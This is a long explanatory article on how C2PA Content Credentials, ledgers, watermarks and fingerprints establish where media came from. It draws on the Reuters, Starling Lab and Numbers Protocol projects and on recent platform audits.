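# Blockchains and C2PA Content Credentials: what a ledger adds to proving where media came from

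## How Content Credentials work and where a blockchain could come in

Content Credentials are signed records of where a digital file came from and what has happened to it since. They can accompany photographs, videos, sound recordings and PDFs, and they list details such as the camera or AI model that produced the file and the edits that followed. The signature lets software detect whether anyone has altered the file or the record after signing. The standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a body within the Linux Foundation, and is commonly called C2PA too.

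A blockchain is a list of entries that many computers copy from one another, designed so that nobody can remove or change an old entry without others noticing. Some projects record details of media files on a blockchain, often alongside Content Credentials. People in the field disagree about what this adds to the signed record that Content Credentials already provide.

### Who makes the standard

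Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's announcements. Its steering committee has changed since. In July 2026 IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, listed its members as Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Later that month C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined the committee. Apple, which is not a member of the committee, introduced a separate design called Apple Reference Image in September 2026, in which the iPhone's image sensor itself signs the pixels (Apple, 2026).

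The Content Authenticity Initiative is a separate organisation from C2PA, which writes the specification, but their similar purposes make them easy to confuse. Adobe founded the Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology. It recruits users and publishes free software that implements the C2PA standard.

Software that reads Content Credentials extracts the information the creator or publisher put there and checks that nobody has tampered with it. As IPTC explains, the software does not test for AI. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* compare a credential to the nutrition label on a cereal box. A box without a label may hold perfectly good cereal, but the buyer can't tell from the box.

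### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file, and even a small change to the file gives a completely different number. Under SHA-256, a common method that C2PA also uses, "hello" has a 64-character hash that starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody can rebuild a photograph from its hash, and there is no known practical way to make two files with the same hash.

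A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner of the private key uses it to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for that message. If a newspaper signs a picture and a stranger alters one pixel, the check fails. But the stranger can sign the altered picture with their own key, and that signature will pass a check against the stranger's public key, so a reader also has to know whose key it is.

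A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder until a certain date. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank.

### One photograph, from camera to newspaper

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The steps below follow the photograph example in version 2.2 (May 2025) of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. The current version is 2.4.

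The camera's software first writes a set of assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as the camera model, a thumbnail and perhaps the time and place. Every record must include two assertions, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). One lists actions, in this case only that the camera created the picture. The other, the "hard binding", contains a hash of the picture. The software then writes a claim, a short document that lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with the camera's private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file.

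This nesting lets one signature protect everything. If someone changes the pixels, they no longer match the hash in the binding. If that person also rewrites the binding to match the new pixels, it no longer matches its own hash in the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature fails. However, the claim separates assertions the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and only the created ones count as the signer's, according to C2PA's explainer.

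The camera's clock is weak evidence of the date because its owner can set it. If the camera is online, its software can send a hash to a timestamp authority, a trusted service that adds the current time, signs the two together and sends the result back. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page compares this to using a notary. The authority receives only the hash, not the picture. Its timestamp shows that the signed record existed by that time, but a photograph taken last year can still get a timestamp with today's date.

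Timestamps also allow a manifest to pass validation after its certificate expires. The validator (the software that checks a manifest) compares the certificate's dates with the stamped time. If there is no stamp, it uses the current date, so the manifest fails once the certificate has expired. A photographer who was offline during the flood can have a stamp added later, provided the certificate is still valid.

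Back at the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph. Cropping changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore adds a second manifest. When the editor opens the file, the program checks the camera's manifest and records the result. On export, it records the crop, computes a new hash, lists the camera's manifest as the "parent" of the new one, and signs the new manifest with its own key.

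The camera's manifest is still in the file, and anyone can check its signature. But a reader who has only the cropped version cannot check whether the camera's hash matched the original pixels, because some of those pixels are gone. C2PA acknowledges that the reader must instead rely on the editing program's note that the hash matched when the file was opened. A chain of manifests therefore depends heavily on its most recent signer. According to C2PA, if someone had cropped the picture earlier with a program that ignores C2PA, the next signer would implicitly vouch for that crop too.

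According to IPTC, the current rules allow only hardware or software tools to sign manifests, and a publisher adds its name in a separate identity assertion with a second certificate. Until tools for blacking out sensitive details are more widespread, IPTC also advises newsrooms to strip all earlier manifests before publication and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to attest to. This protects sources, but someone checking the flood picture may find only the newspaper's manifest and not the camera's.

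### An image from an AI model

An AI-generated image goes through the same process but starts differently. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the steps. Software run by the company that operates the model records that the file is new, marks it as AI-generated, notes the tool and the time, and then signs and embeds the manifest. To mark the file as AI-generated, the software sets the digitalSourceType field to trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which means that a trained model produced it.

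C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) also describes a manifest assertion for the model's identity and the degree of human oversight, and a way to record the prompt, reference images and random seed. If a designer later paints a lamp post out of the image, the editing program adds a second manifest, as with the photograph. Each action can carry its own AI marker, so one file can show that a person made the original and a model altered one corner of it.

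OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach credentials to their AI output. But these labels depend on the company adding them, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't have to attach any.

### What a validator checks

A reader who loads the cropped flood picture into a validator sets off a series of tests on the newest manifest:

1. Does the hash in the manifest match the file? If it doesn't, the validator cannot tell whether someone changed the file or whether this manifest belongs to another file.
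2. Does the signature fit the claim and the public key?
3. Does the signer's certificate lead back, through the authorities that issued it, to an entry on the trust list, which is the list of certificate authorities that C2PA has approved?
4. Is there a timestamp, and does the service that issued it trace back to C2PA's second trust list, the one for timestamp authorities?
5. Had the issuer revoked the certificate by then? An online query about this can reveal to an observer which file someone is looking at, so the specification makes the query optional.

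In C2PA's guidance, a credential is "valid" if it is intact, and "trusted" if its signer is also on the trust list. Anyone can make a certificate at home and produce a valid manifest, but a trusted one requires a certificate from an approved authority, which issues them for products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and others were waiting to be assessed.

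A "trusted" result on the flood picture shows that nobody has altered the file since the editing program signed it, that the key belonged to an approved product, and, if there is a timestamp, that the signed record existed by a certain time. It does not show whether the street was really flooded, whether the caption names the right town, or what lay outside the frame. The Content Authenticity Initiative concedes that a C2PA camera pointed at a print of an AI-generated picture will sign the result as an ordinary photograph, because the camera cannot analyse what is in front of it.

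SMPTE, which sets technical standards for film and television, has reached the same view. It surveyed 127 professionals on the subject and concluded that provenance technology cannot by itself determine whether content is truthful, as Priestley (2026) reports in *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity*.

### When the manifest is missing

Every test so far requires the manifest to still be in the file, but many platforms remove it. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy in a manifest repository, a database from which software can fetch it later. Software can't use the file's hash to find the manifest, because the hash changes when a platform resizes the picture.

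A fingerprint is a number computed from how a picture looks, and it stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Music-recognition apps work similarly when they identify a song from a few noisy seconds. A watermark is an invisible signal in the pixels or an inaudible one in the sound. A publisher might hide the number 48213 in the flood picture, and a program could read it from a screenshot and look up the matching record. Both methods make mistakes, and C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found through a fingerprint.

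### Three things people call a blockchain

A ledger is an append-only record, and several operators each keep a copy. For example, six archives might keep the same numbered list of hashes and add to it only by agreement. If one archive deletes entry 40, its list no longer matches the other five. Each new batch of entries usually also includes a hash of the previous batch, so changing an old entry invalidates every later batch. Writing a file's hash to a ledger is called anchoring. One anchored hash can cover thousands of files if someone hashes each file and then hashes the list of those hashes.

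On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can run a copy, and anyone who pays the fee can add entries. The rules for agreeing on new entries make it extremely expensive to rewrite old ones, even for a large group acting together. A consortium ledger is run by a closed group, such as ten news agencies, that decides who can add entries. It is cheaper to run, but outsiders have to trust the members not to collude.

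A single operator can run an append-only log, though this is not strictly a ledger. The operator regularly publishes a signed hash of the whole log, and anyone who kept an earlier hash can demand proof that the old entries are still there. Web browsers already rely on such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued. The operator can still refuse entries or shut the log down, and outsiders have to compare the hashes they received to catch an operator who shows different people different versions. But a task that such a log can handle does not justify using a public blockchain.

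### What the parties say

The Content Authenticity Initiative writes that Content Credentials can work with blockchain systems but "don't require or directly use blockchain technology". Its examples of projects that combine the two are Starling Lab, a research centre set up by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, and Numbers Protocol, which runs its own blockchain for media records.

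IPTC says in its FAQ that users don't need a blockchain. It adds that some of the databases behind watermarks run on distributed ledgers, though most are simple online databases. C2PA cites complexity, environmental concerns and trouble with scale as reasons not to use a blockchain. Complexity is the hardest of these objections to answer. The environmental objection applies to Bitcoin, which consumes electricity by design, but hardly at all to Ethereum since 2022 or to a consortium ledger. Anchoring many files under one hash eases the problem of scale.

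C2PA has not ruled out using a ledger. C2PA (2024) listed a task force on ledgers in slides it presented to a web standards group. A year later, the C2PA white paper described decentralised look-up of lost manifests as an open area of discussion, and some members had built trial systems for it.

Numbers Protocol's *What's the difference between Numbers and C2PA* makes the case for combining C2PA with a blockchain. It argues that C2PA keeps the history inside the file, so a person needs the right copy of the file to see it, whereas a blockchain keeps the history where anyone can look. Using both, it claims, gives a "more comprehensive and reliable" system. Numbers Protocol has a product to sell, and the same page mentions new ways to earn money from media, but the weakness it points to is real. The page does not show that the copy outside the file has to be on a blockchain, since the manifest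 repositories that C2PA's standard provides for also hold outside copies.

The real disagreement, then, is over which tasks the signed manifest and its supporting services leave undone, and whether a ledger does them better. There are five candidates:

1. Date a file. An entry on a ledger shows that a hash existed by a certain time, as a timestamp authority's stamp does, without resting on the word of a single authority.
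2. Keep its record. A manifest repository lasts as long as somebody pays for it. Copies with many operators might outlive any one of them.
3. Help find a lost record. A fingerprint or watermark is useful only to someone who knows which database to search, and a shared ledger could serve as the common index.
4. Replace or check the authorities behind the keys. C2PA decides which certificate authorities count. A ledger could let signers publish keys without them, or expose an authority that issues a certificate it shouldn't.
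5. Vouch for the scene, that is, for the water in the street. The operators of a ledger receive a hash and have no means of knowing whether the picture behind it is honest, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

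## What Starling Lab and Numbers Protocol record on a blockchain

Starling Lab and Numbers Protocol use ledgers mainly to date files and keep records about them. They write hashes and short descriptions to a blockchain rather than whole photographs, because every operator would otherwise have to store every picture.

### Eight photographs, one entry

Suppose the photographer of the flooded street took eight pictures that day. Software hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result to get H12, and makes H34, H56 and H78 in the same way. Joining and hashing these in pairs gives H1234 and H5678, which cover four pictures each, and doing the same with those two gives the root, which covers all eight. This structure is a Merkle tree, and only its root goes on the ledger.

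A year later an editor doubts picture 3. The photographer sends her the picture and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. Her software then works up the tree:

1. It hashes the picture to get H3.
2. It hashes H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It hashes H1234 with H5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the root on the ledger, picture 3 was in the batch. The editor doesn't need to see the other seven. Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a batch of a million pictures needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The ledger holds neither the picture nor those hashes, so somebody has to keep both.

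If the ledger dates the entry to 6 p.m. on 4 May, picture 3 existed by then, because nobody could have computed that root without H3. As with an ordinary timestamp, the picture may be much older. The entry doesn't identify the photographer, since anyone with a copy of a file can hash it. Someone could copy a real picture from a website and register it before its owner does. The entry also isn't evidence that the flood happened, because a forger can generate a flood picture and anchor it hours before the real photographers register theirs.

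*AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft design for a media ledger, notes that two publishers might sign the same file and suggests that software could consider only the oldest record. That rule requires honest publishers to always register before anyone else gets the file. It also fails against a thief who resizes the picture slightly, because the new file has a new hash with no earlier entry.

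### 78 Days

Starling Lab's *Starling Framework* divides the lab's work into three steps: capture, store and verify. Capture means signing a file as close to its creation as possible. Storing means spreading copies over several networks and registering hashes on ledgers. Verifying means showing the accumulated evidence to readers or investigators.

The lab tried all three with Reuters between the US election of November 2020 and the inauguration in January 2021. Dotan and Philips (2021) published the resulting archive in *78 Days*. It holds more than 250 images, according to Filecoin (2021), whose storage network the project used.

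Only a few of the photographs were signed at capture. On inauguration day the Reuters photographer Brendan McDermid used an HTC phone with an app that Numbers had helped to build. The app hashed each photo together with the time, location and other sensor readings, and the phone signed the hash with a key held in its secure hardware. On the other evenings, by Starling Lab's own account, the photo editor Kevin Coombs took pictures from the newswire and registered them. The ledger record for those pictures therefore starts when he registered them, after they had been taken and distributed. The partners' publicity blurred this difference. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI spotlight* described all 78 days of photographs as "created with cryptographically secure metadata".

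Copies of the photos were stored on Filecoin, where storage providers have to keep proving that they still hold a file, and on IPFS, a network that finds files by their hashes. Each caption or byline that an editor added went to a private ledger on IBM's cloud. Hedera, a public ledger, then recorded the order and time of each entry.

For the verify step, the project relied mostly on signed records inside the files. A test version of Photoshop logged edits and wrote them into the image in the Content Authenticity Initiative's format, a forerunner of C2PA's. The main example was a side-by-side picture of the 2009, 2017 and 2021 inaugurations. Readers could see how the editors had cropped and arranged the three photographs.

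Without the ledgers, readers could still have seen those edits, but the project would have lost an outside date for each caption change. Without the distributed storage, it would also have lost the copies beyond the control of Reuters and a single cloud company. Starling Lab thought those copies mattered more after Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in the days following the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But several libraries could also hold copies on ordinary servers. The lab conceded that bad actors could use decentralised storage to evade accountability. It also cautioned that the project had tested whether the systems worked together, not whether an attacker could break them, and nobody had secured the handoffs between them against attack.

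### The Reuters–Canon pilot

In a later project, a professional camera made the first signature. Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* describes how Violeta Santos Moura photographed eastern Ukraine in March and April 2023 with one of six prototype Canon cameras. Each camera had its own private key, installed at the factory. When she pressed the shutter, the camera hashed the pixels and the accompanying data, such as time and place, and signed the result. This signature used a custom scheme, so C2PA was used only later, for the edits.

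The camera sent its files to the newsroom's photo system over Wi-Fi. Starling Lab's server immediately downloaded each original and checked its signature. It put encrypted copies on IPFS, Filecoin and Storj, another distributed storage service. It then registered the original on the Avalanche, Numbers and LikeCoin blockchains, and on Bitcoin through the OpenTimestamps service.

Edits were harder to record because the photo system overwrote the old version of a picture whenever someone changed it, and kept no log. Starling Lab therefore recorded every change both in a C2PA manifest and in a separate database whose hashes it anchored to Hedera.

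Someone who controls a newsroom's server can strip a file's manifests and sign a different history. If the earlier hashes are also on a ledger that the newsroom doesn't run, the rewritten database will no longer match them. This protects readers against whoever keeps the records, which the manifest alone does not do, and it is the strongest use of a ledger in either Reuters project. However, the ledger can't reveal an edit that nobody logged.

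The pilot's photo system altered every file on upload, which broke the C2PA manifests. A public tool for viewing Hedera entries also stopped working without warning, so the engineers had to switch to others. The cameras could sign single shots but not bursts or video. Reuters and the lab published only two of the photographs with their records because of the danger to people in a war zone.

### The Kharkiv submissions

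Starling Lab's best-known legal work concerns attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine, in March 2022. The lab and Hala Systems, a company that builds civilian warning systems, sent a dossier to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 10 June 2022. They sent a second on 17 January 2023 with new photographs of two of the schools. Anyone may send the prosecutor information under Article 15 of the court's founding treaty, so neither submission was evidence in a trial.

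The investigators began with 144 Telegram posts that they could place on a map, and the first dossier focused on five attacks. Simon's *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC* explains how the team saved the posts as web archives and signed them with the certificates that secured the two organisations' own websites. People in Kharkiv took the later photographs with ProofMode, a phone app that records sensor data and has outside services confirm the hash and time. The material therefore had ordinary signatures and timestamps before it had any ledger entries.

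The USC Shoah Foundation's *Starling Lab and Hala Systems file Cryptographic Submission of Evidence* (2022) names seven ledgers that held data about every item: Avalanche, Hedera, Flow, Polkadot's Moonbeam, Bitcoin, Ethereum and LikeCoin. Simon's later account mentions only Avalanche and LikeCoin. The companies behind four of the seven joined a supporting alliance on the day of the announcement, so sponsorship may explain the number as much as need does. The alliance's early backers included a Filecoin foundation and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year.

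The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, the second backer, argues that even an untrusted source could hand over the files, because prosecutors could check them against the registrations. The check would show that nobody had altered a file since Starling Lab registered it, but not what had happened to a video before someone posted it on Telegram. The investigators used older methods for that, such as comparing the buildings in a video with satellite images.

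No Starling Lab account reports that a judge relied on a ledger entry. Simon writes that the prosecutor's staff were unfamiliar with the techniques, and that the team gave them spreadsheets with links to each entry. He concedes that the extra proof is "not strictly necessary today", because the ICC decides whether to admit evidence by weighing its relevance, probative value and the prejudice it might cause. Kelley (2024) also calls the court's rules permissive and expects them to let in open-source material from Ukraine. The court may become stricter. Quick (2026) complains in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the court still has no forensic standards for authenticating digital evidence. The closest thing to official approval is the UN Human Rights Council's recognition in May 2023, which Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz* lists under the words "an emerging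 good practice".

Simon answers that war crimes trials can take decades, and that by then judges will have seen many convincing fakes. This is a good argument for dating evidence early, since a video reliably dated to June 2022 cannot have come from a generator that appeared in 2026. But any date the court trusts would do, whether from a ledger or a timestamp authority.

Simon worries that a method that needs its own engineers would disadvantage defence lawyers who could not afford to examine the evidence properly. He expects distributed storage to keep costs down, but gives no figures for the Kharkiv work.

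### What Numbers Protocol writes down

Bofu Chen and Tammy Yang of Numbers Protocol were among the lead engineers of 78 Days. They later wrote a standard for registering media on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, Chen and Yang (2023), in *ERC-7053*. It defines an operation called a commit, which records three items:

- the account that made the entry
- the file's content identifier, which software computes from its hash
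- a free text field for other data about the file.

The file is stored off the blockchain, typically on IPFS, where the same identifier serves as its address. If the owner later corrects a caption, a new commit adds the correction and the old entry remains.

Chen and Yang's sample program lets any account make a commit about any file. A reader who finds five entries for the flood picture must decide which account to believe, and an account is only a long number until someone connects it to a person. Chen and Yang say that the standard does not check the content behind an identifier.

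Numbers sells its tools under the name Capture and says they automatically add C2PA data to every file a customer uploads. A signature added at upload is weaker evidence than one made in a camera, because it can't show what happened to the file before the upload. The company's phone app, ProofSnap, signs and registers pictures as the user takes them.

Capture's C2PA signing service uses certificates issued by Truepic, so the company depends on the same system of certificate authorities as firms that use no blockchain. This dependence continues after the first signature. For example, the *2026/04/24 Weekly Summary Letter* (Tammy, 2026) announced a new version of ProofSnap with a renewed certificate.

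Numbers first used other companies' blockchains, then launched its own in early 2023 with technology from Avalanche. Numbers Protocol's *Why Numbers Mainnet is permissioned* calls it a "permissioned public chain". Anyone can read it, but Numbers decides who may install programs on it. The company says this keeps out unrelated financial apps and that it wants to lift the restriction eventually. According to Numbers Protocol's *Numbers Network* (2022), an administrator also admits the validators, the computers that approve new entries. In practice the chain is closer to a consortium ledger than to Bitcoin, with one company controlling admission. Customers who object can use Numbers' programs on Ethereum, Avalanche or Hedera instead.

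The chain's currency is its own token, NUM. Holders can trade it on exchanges or stake it, which means locking it up in return for rewards. None of this makes a photograph's record more reliable, though fees and rewards can help pay for running the chain.

There are few public figures on usage. Numbers Protocol's *2026/02/20 Weekly Summary Letter* (2026) reports an internal record of roughly 7,000 transactions a day and credits it to a new portal that paid users rewards. Half of the reward pool was gone in about 12 hours. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people register photographs.

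A permanent record can also harm the people it describes. A slide in *Open Source Decentralized Network Ensuring Provenance for Digital Media* (Chen, 2024) shows a sample record for a Ukrainian child's drawing, with the child's first name, age and city labeled as "on-chain" metadata. The design allows updates, but an update can't erase what an earlier entry disclosed, even if the family later asks for its removal.

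In the Kharkiv project, Starling Lab encrypted the files and made only hashes public. This is much safer, but anyone who has the same file can still compute its hash and find out when someone registered it. Starling Lab's *Image authentication* warns that the technology could be used to unmask photographers and their sources.

### Would a shared database do as well?

Starling Lab's *Distributed Storage* argues that standard databases lack the transparency an archive needs to prove that nobody has changed a file. This is fair criticism of a database with one administrator, who can edit an entry without leaving a trace. It applies much less if every entry is signed and several institutions keep copies of the database and publish hashes of the whole list.

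In AMP, the Microsoft design, a publisher signed a manifest and put it in an ordinary database, where a browser could find it quickly. The manifest's hash and the publisher's signature were recorded on a ledger run by a consortium of media organisations, whose members would vote on rules and admissions. The ledger arranged its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signed the root. It also issued a receipt for each entry, which anyone could check later without contacting the ledger.

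England and colleagues estimated that such a service might receive a billion entries a day, or about 11,600 a second. Their ledger handled around 30,000 a second with seven computers, only slightly fewer than with one. The ledger had no token or mining. If a publisher withdrew a manifest, the database deleted it and the ledger added a notice of withdrawal.

C2PA, which Microsoft helped found the following year, also uses signed manifests, certificates and look-up databases, but it requires no ledger. It therefore lacks AMP's complete list of what each publisher had registered, but publishers don't have to set up and govern a consortium before anyone can sign a picture.

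A large public blockchain still has two advantages over a consortium. It has too many operators for a government or a group of insiders to pressure them all, and those operators can't easily refuse an entry. An activist whose government controls the local archives might need both protections, but they are rarely necessary for a news agency that registers its own pictures.

Small blockchains offer less assurance that records will last. LikeCoin, one of the ledgers that Starling Lab used for the Kharkiv files and the Canon pilot, has been moving to a token on another network. One of its founders warned in web3dom's *LikeCoin 3.0 Green Paper* (2024) that validators might shut down their servers after the move. LikeCoin's *Action Required* (2026) gave token holders until 2 February 2026 to switch but did not mention the media records on the old chain. Starling Lab's habit of registering on several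 ledgers therefore looks sensible.

Other chains have closed altogether. Lisk shut its network on 2 November 2026, and The Block's *Harmony to fully sunset Layer 1, proposes token migration to Ethereum* (2026) reports that Harmony plans to do the same, citing threats from state actors and AI agents. Anyone can save a copy of a closed chain, but readers then have to trust whoever saved it. Append-only logs with a single operator also end. Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates, retires its transparency logs after the period they cover. Retiring a log does little harm once its certificates have expired, but a war crimes archive has to last much longer.

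Low fees are one reason projects choose small chains. LikeCoin built its own after an ordinary Ethereum transaction came to cost around ten dollars, and Numbers Protocol advertises its chain as "cost-effective" in *Numbers Blockchain*. Merkle trees make low fees much less important because many files can share one transaction. If a million photographs share a ten-dollar fee, each costs a thousandth of a cent. OpenTimestamps already does this by collecting hashes from many users and writing one root to Bitcoin, but it provides only a date. An archive that wants to keep the pictures, captions and edit histories still needs storage and somebody to pay for it.

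## Finding the provenance record after a platform removes it

A copy of a picture on social media usually has no manifest in it. Even if an archive has kept the provenance record safe for decades, someone who sees that copy has to find the record before they can use it.

### How a manifest goes missing

When someone uploads the flood picture to a social network, the network typically decodes the image, shrinks it and recompresses it into a new file, often without the manifest. A screenshot always loses the manifest, because the phone saves only what is on the screen. Editing programs can lose it too. Numbers Protocol's *The Role of Blockchain in Securing Content Without C2PA Labels* describes a test in which an OpenAI image went into Adobe Firefly as a WebP file and came out as a PNG that had Adobe's record of the edit but not OpenAI's record.

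C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against complete removal of the provenance record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that credentials should be used alongside watermarks and logs and cannot replace them.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating every picture without a manifest as suspect would require people to attach credentials to everything, real or synthetic, and websites to preserve them. Until then, the rule would mostly cast suspicion on honest people, such as a witness with an old phone.

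### What platforms keep

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). None of them kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", and viewers had to open the description to find out.

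A platform can also read a manifest on upload, add its own label and then discard the manifest, so labelled posts and preserved manifests need to be counted separately. The news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and only 169 received a correct label. Some platforms recognise credentials from only some companies. According to IPTC, Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, and the two companies use different versions of the specification.

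The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), used 17 files from ten AI tools. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers uploaded them on 21 September 2026 and looked for labels a day later. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, or 36 of 59 in all. This rate is higher than Indicator's, though the files and platforms were different.

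The researchers then downloaded the posts wherever the platform allowed it and found that most of the original signals were gone. Some YouTube downloads contained C2PA data, and TikTok had added its own AI labels to the files in C2PA form. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools are designed to detect had mostly survived. All three tests used AI-generated files, so they are weaker evidence of what happens to a signed press photograph.

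### What the law requires

From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show it to users and, as far as is technically feasible, retain it. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California must let users add such data at capture. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), summarised these requirements as they stood in January 2026, when amendments were still pending.

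To comply, a platform that recompresses the flood picture would have to add its own signed manifest, as the editing program did after the crop. Copying the old manifest into the new file would not be enough. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding their own manifests, but this would still not help with screenshots.

The EU's AI Act requires the companies that provide AI systems, not the platforms that distribute the output, to mark synthetic media in a machine-readable way. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. In January the EU was still drafting a code of practice setting out one way to comply. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, with prominent labels as one suggested measure.

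Young and colleagues' and Rijsbosch and colleagues' accounts of these rules describe metadata and watermarks as ways to comply, and neither account mentions a ledger. California's rules also call for AI companies' hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. Young and colleagues say nobody can currently build such a mark.

### Searching with an altered copy

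A record on a blockchain survives whatever a platform does to the file, as Numbers Protocol and other advocates of ledgers argue. But the reader still has to find that record from the altered copy.

Suppose the newspaper registered the flood picture on a ledger under its SHA-256 hash. A reader saves a copy from a social network, hashes it and searches the ledger for that hash. The search finds nothing, although the entry is still there, because the network recompressed the picture and this changed its hash.

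A fingerprint can still be matched after small changes to the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each darker one, giving 64 bits. Recompression might push three borderline squares across the average, so the copy's fingerprint differs from the original's in 3 bits. A search that accepts up to 3 differences still finds the entry.

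Only 43,745 of the 18 quintillion possible fingerprints are within 3 bits of a given one, but false matches are more common than they would be if pictures were spread evenly among them, because a great many photographs have a bright sky above a dark street. Deliberate edits are a worse problem. A forger who erases a person from the corner of the flood picture might change only one square, which leaves the doctored picture 1 bit from the original, while the undoctored copy is 3 bits away. The search finds the right record for both, so someone has to compare the copy with the original or with a thumbnail in the manifest to see whether it was doctored.

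Numbers Protocol's own example has the same difficulty. A customer took a photograph with the company's app, which registered it on the blockchain, and then edited it in Firefly. The edit removed a woman in a hat from the bottom corner, and it also removed the credentials. The company's AI search engine found the original, and the blockchain entry supplied the creator and the time. Comparing the two pictures would show a reader that the woman had been removed, but anyone who took the match as proof of authenticity would be misled. Since the search engine found the original, the record could just as well have been in an ordinary database.

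A watermark makes the search simpler because its hidden number leads straight to one record, as long as the mark survives. But someone could transfer the mark to a different picture, which would then lead to the flood picture's record. C2PA therefore suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest, so that software can check whether the marked picture resembles the one the manifest describes.

C2PA has also published a common interface for these searches. A reader's software can compute the fingerprint on the reader's device and send it to a manifest store without uploading the picture.

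The search can expose a replaced manifest as well as recover a missing one. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a man takes an old video of civil unrest, removes its manifest and signs a new one to pass the video off as recent. A news producer searches by fingerprint and finds the original manifest, which has an earlier timestamp. This works only if the person who filmed the video had put her manifest in a store.

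C2PA's guidance says that trust in the search depends on the integrity of the store, and that a ledger might be a good way to ensure it. A store can't alter a signed manifest without detection, but it can delete one, or return a later manifest and omit the earlier one. A ledger of everything the store has accepted would let outsiders detect both, as would an append-only log whose hashes others keep.

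### SynthID

Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark for AI output that other companies now use. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it in files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. The Washington Post reported that the public had no access to a SynthID detector in October 2025. By September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues could check for the watermark through Gemini.

SynthID's watermark survives on social networks, which gives it an advantage over embedded manifests. A reader who detects it can infer that the file probably came from a participating AI system. But the auditors tested only whether the mark was present, not whether it led back to a full record of the file's history. A photograph straight from a camera has no such mark, and neither does the output of an open model unless the user adds one.

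Watermark detection is generally probabilistic, so detectors sometimes miss a mark or report one that isn't there. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed strong watermarks with little visible or audible damage. An attacker who works out how a mark is made can also forge it. A public detector helps honest readers but also gives attackers something to test against, and the study recommends extra safeguards before a company opens one to the public.

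### Microsoft's two routes to high confidence

Young and colleagues also worked out what a validator could conclude if a company used manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service creates and signs the file, and databases link each watermark and fingerprint to the right manifest. The manifest check then has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. They identified 60 combinations of results that could occur, given known attacks and errors.

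Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence, and all 20 depend on one of two routes:

1. The file still contains its manifest, the signature is valid, and the hash in the manifest matches the file.
2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a copy in a manifest store, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

High confidence here means that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements.

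The second route still needs an exact hash match. It works if someone has removed the manifest but left the picture data unchanged. It fails for the reader's recompressed flood picture, even if the watermark is readable, because the hash no longer matches. The reader has probably found the right record but can't rule out an edit. Young and colleagues class such results as low confidence and advise against showing them to the general public, who might trust them too much. Investigators could still use them.

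Most pictures on social media have been recompressed, so this is a severe limit. Moving the manifest to a ledger would not remove it, because a recompressed picture does not match its old hash, wherever the hash is stored.

None of the 20 combinations depends on a fingerprint. A search by fingerprint can return several matches, and attackers can adjust a picture so that it escapes a match or causes a false one. A small edit can also change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The study is arguably too strict when a fingerprint leads to a manifest whose exact hash matches the file. It still gives that result its lowest confidence rating and calls for human review, even though the same hash check makes the watermark route reliable.

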